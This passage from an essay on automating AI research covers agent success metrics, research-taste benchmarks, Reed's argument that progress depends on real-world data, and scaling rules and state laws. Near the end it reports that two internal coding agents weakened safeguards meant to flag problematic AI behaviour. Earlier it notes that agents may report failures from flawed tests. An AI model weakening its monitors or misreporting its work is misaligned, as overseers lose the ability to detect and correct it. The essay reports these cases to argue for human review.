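Success rates can rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers change which tasks they delegate. For example, if agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 52%. If researchers learn from experience and make monitoring 80% of what they delegate, the rate rises to about 68%. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder work, which would lower the rate. The increases in both time bands were large, but they are not a direct measure of ability.

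The other difficulty is deciding what counts as success. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's earlier charts, from September, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Such tasks are common in research, where an agent may report that an idea failed when the agent had tested it incorrectly. In the September data, people intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, and each time someone had to notice that the agent was going wrong.

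OpenAI says "humans are still central to AI development", as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Its researchers are fewer and harder to replace than the raters and contractors, so they could slow a developer considerably by refusing to work.

However, agents are reducing the harm that such a refusal would do to a company. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. These figures suggest that a company could lose a fair number of researchers and still do more research than it did before it had the agents. The few researchers who decide what the agents should work on would be harder to replace.

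### Choosing what to study

Researchers call the ability to pick worthwhile experiments "research taste". *TastyBench*, a project to measure it in language models, describes taste as a multiplier on computing power, since a researcher who picks better experiments learns more from each one. Choosing experiments would be the natural role for people to remain indispensable in.

Part of research taste is the tactical skill of designing experiments that distinguish between rival explanations and interpreting ambiguous results. If a model could reach the same conclusions with half as many experiments, its developer would gain as much as from doubling the computing power available for experiments. A developer could measure this skill by giving models and human experts the same problem and the same budget. But because someone else would have chosen the problem, the test would not show whether the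 model could tell which problems are worth studying.

Anthropic came closer to testing that with a benchmark called TASTE, made from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers judged which proposal in each pair was better, and models are scored on how often they agree. Claude Fable 5 did best, scoring 60% when it reasoned at length and 48% when it reasoned briefly. Guessing would score about 50%, and with only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Other researchers agreed with the original judgments an estimated 77% of the time.

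People therefore seemed to have an advantage, at least over that model. But the researchers' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time before they discussed their scores and dropped the judgements they felt unsure about. Nobody ran all the proposed experiments to find out who was right, so a model that disagrees with the experts might have worse or better taste than they do.

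A developer can train a model to choose experiments when the outcome can soon be measured as a lower loss or a faster program. The developer has much less to train the model on when a research direction takes years to produce results, or when the aim is a safer model and people disagree about what "safer" means.

### The argument that progress must wait for the world

Even a company with fully automated research might depend on people outside it. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research will not quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target. Reed expects an isolated AI that improves itself against benchmarks to look increasingly capable without getting better at most things outside the laboratory.

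He starts from the premise that a model needs practice to become good at most tasks. He cites the unevenness of current models as evidence. If they were accumulating a single general intelligence, they would not pass law exams long before they could practise law. Developers also act as though skills don't transfer well, since they pay for training environments that each fix one weakness.

Reed then claims that the material for such practice mostly doesn't exist. The internet is full of writing about negotiation but has few step-by-step records of negotiations that a model could learn from. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the code people have put online is the work itself. He argues that more efficient learning would not help in other fields, because a model cannot learn from data that nobody has recorded.

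Reed gives two reasons to doubt that automated researchers could simulate the missing practice. First, they would have to judge success at tasks they did not yet understand. He illustrates this difficulty with the maintainers who rejected code that had passed its tests. Second, and more speculatively, he argues that some of the information does not exist until people act. Customers reveal whether they want a product by buying it or not, so a simulator has nothing to copy until they do. He credits this point to the economist Friedrich Hayek and concedes that Ludwig von Mises made it earlier.

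Reed applies the same reasoning to continual learning. A model that learned extremely fast would not need to know much before it was deployed. But to develop such a model, the automated researchers would need varied real problems to test it on. So he concludes that AI companies must deploy their models throughout the economy, and that progress will move at the pace of that deployment.

### Does the argument survive the evidence?

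The premise about practice is too strong if it means that skills never transfer. InstructGPT followed instructions in French after training almost entirely in English, and Absolute Zero's model improved at maths by practising on programs. In both cases, pretraining probably supplied much of the ability. A reader of Reed's essay raised a related objection based on "grokking", in which a network that has only been memorising its training examples suddenly begins to generalise. If general skill can appear suddenly, the unevenness of models' skills so far is a weak guide to the future, though the reader acknowledged that nobody knows where the threshold lies.

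In his notes, Reed weakens the claim about missing data. A company could recreate part of the economy, for instance by building factories and having the workers wear cameras and motion sensors, though he expects this to be slow and expensive. Suppliers of training environments have started on a cheaper version that uses imaginary companies and emails from bankrupt ones. AI companies also use their own systems for programming and for some legal and marketing work, so they can collect experience from that work without waiting for anyone else.

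AI research is one of these exceptions, because researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic use their companies' agents every day, and measurements of loss and speed provide quick feedback. Reed's argument therefore gives little reason to expect AI research to stay dependent on people. It concerns what automated research could achieve in other fields.

The recent evidence of acceleration hardly tests that part of the argument. OpenAI measured its loss on code, where Reed expects models to do best. METR's headline figure for Anthropic comes from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores, and Reed predicts that these scores will rise faster than real ability. OpenAI's task study is better evidence because the agents were doing real work, and its results were uneven in the way he would expect, but all of that work was AI research.

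Rapid AI progress in mathematics makes fast progress in AI research more plausible because both fields offer automatic checks, though an AI experiment costs far more than running a proof checker. It is weaker evidence about other fields. A proof is entirely text, and software such as Lean can check it without human input, but no comparable check exists for the work of a hospital administrator or a diplomat. To match the best people in those jobs, models would have to transfer skills from checkable subjects, or companies would have to gather experience from those jobs for models to train on.

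Companies may be able to gather this data quickly. The same reader also objected that companies will deploy AI first in industries where it is easy, and that data from those industries will improve the models enough to enter harder ones. Reed's bottleneck would then exist but cause little delay. Reed makes a plausible case that AI progress depends on the outside world, but he doesn't estimate how long this dependence would hold it back.

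In this argument, the scarce input is the world's response, not raters' approval. Silver and Sutton would call this response a grounded reward. Much of it comes from people, but some comes from machines and materials, as when a prototype drone crashes.

Customers can't coordinate any better than raters can, but organisations that hold records of real work are better placed. Reed thinks these organisations have far more power than they realise, and he cites Ukraine as a data holder that is using it. He suggests that Europe could do the same with its industrial and scientific data. Reed also expects developers to enter industries themselves, which could let them get round data holders. For example, a law firm that refuses to share its files would have less leverage over a developer that opened its own law firm.

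### What the rules require

Reed doubts that policy should focus on automated AI research, but developers and legislators are concerned about it. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI again. Existing rules do more to make this process visible than to keep people in charge of it.

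Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold if capabilities advance, or the company expects them to advance, at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. In a filing for investors, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met it.

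That definition concerns the pace and cause of progress. A company could be above or below the threshold whether people approved all of its experiments or none of them.

Pachocki's proposal would give people a decision to make. As Kaplan describes it, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to pass a limit until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki has also called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, because loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's response, adds that developers held at a limit would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning,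 which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the wait to find better training methods, then move faster once it ended.

State laws mostly impose reporting duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Neither law requires a company to have a person choose its experiments, approve their results or authorise the next training run.

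A duty to report problems is useful only if someone notices them. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. If agents write and maintain the monitoring software, a person has to review their changes to it, or the company may lose the ability to detect their other changes.

SB 53 requires a developer's published framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and it requires the company to follow that framework. If a framework promises that a person will approve every change to the safeguards, California can penalise the company for breaking the promise, but the company decides whether to make it.
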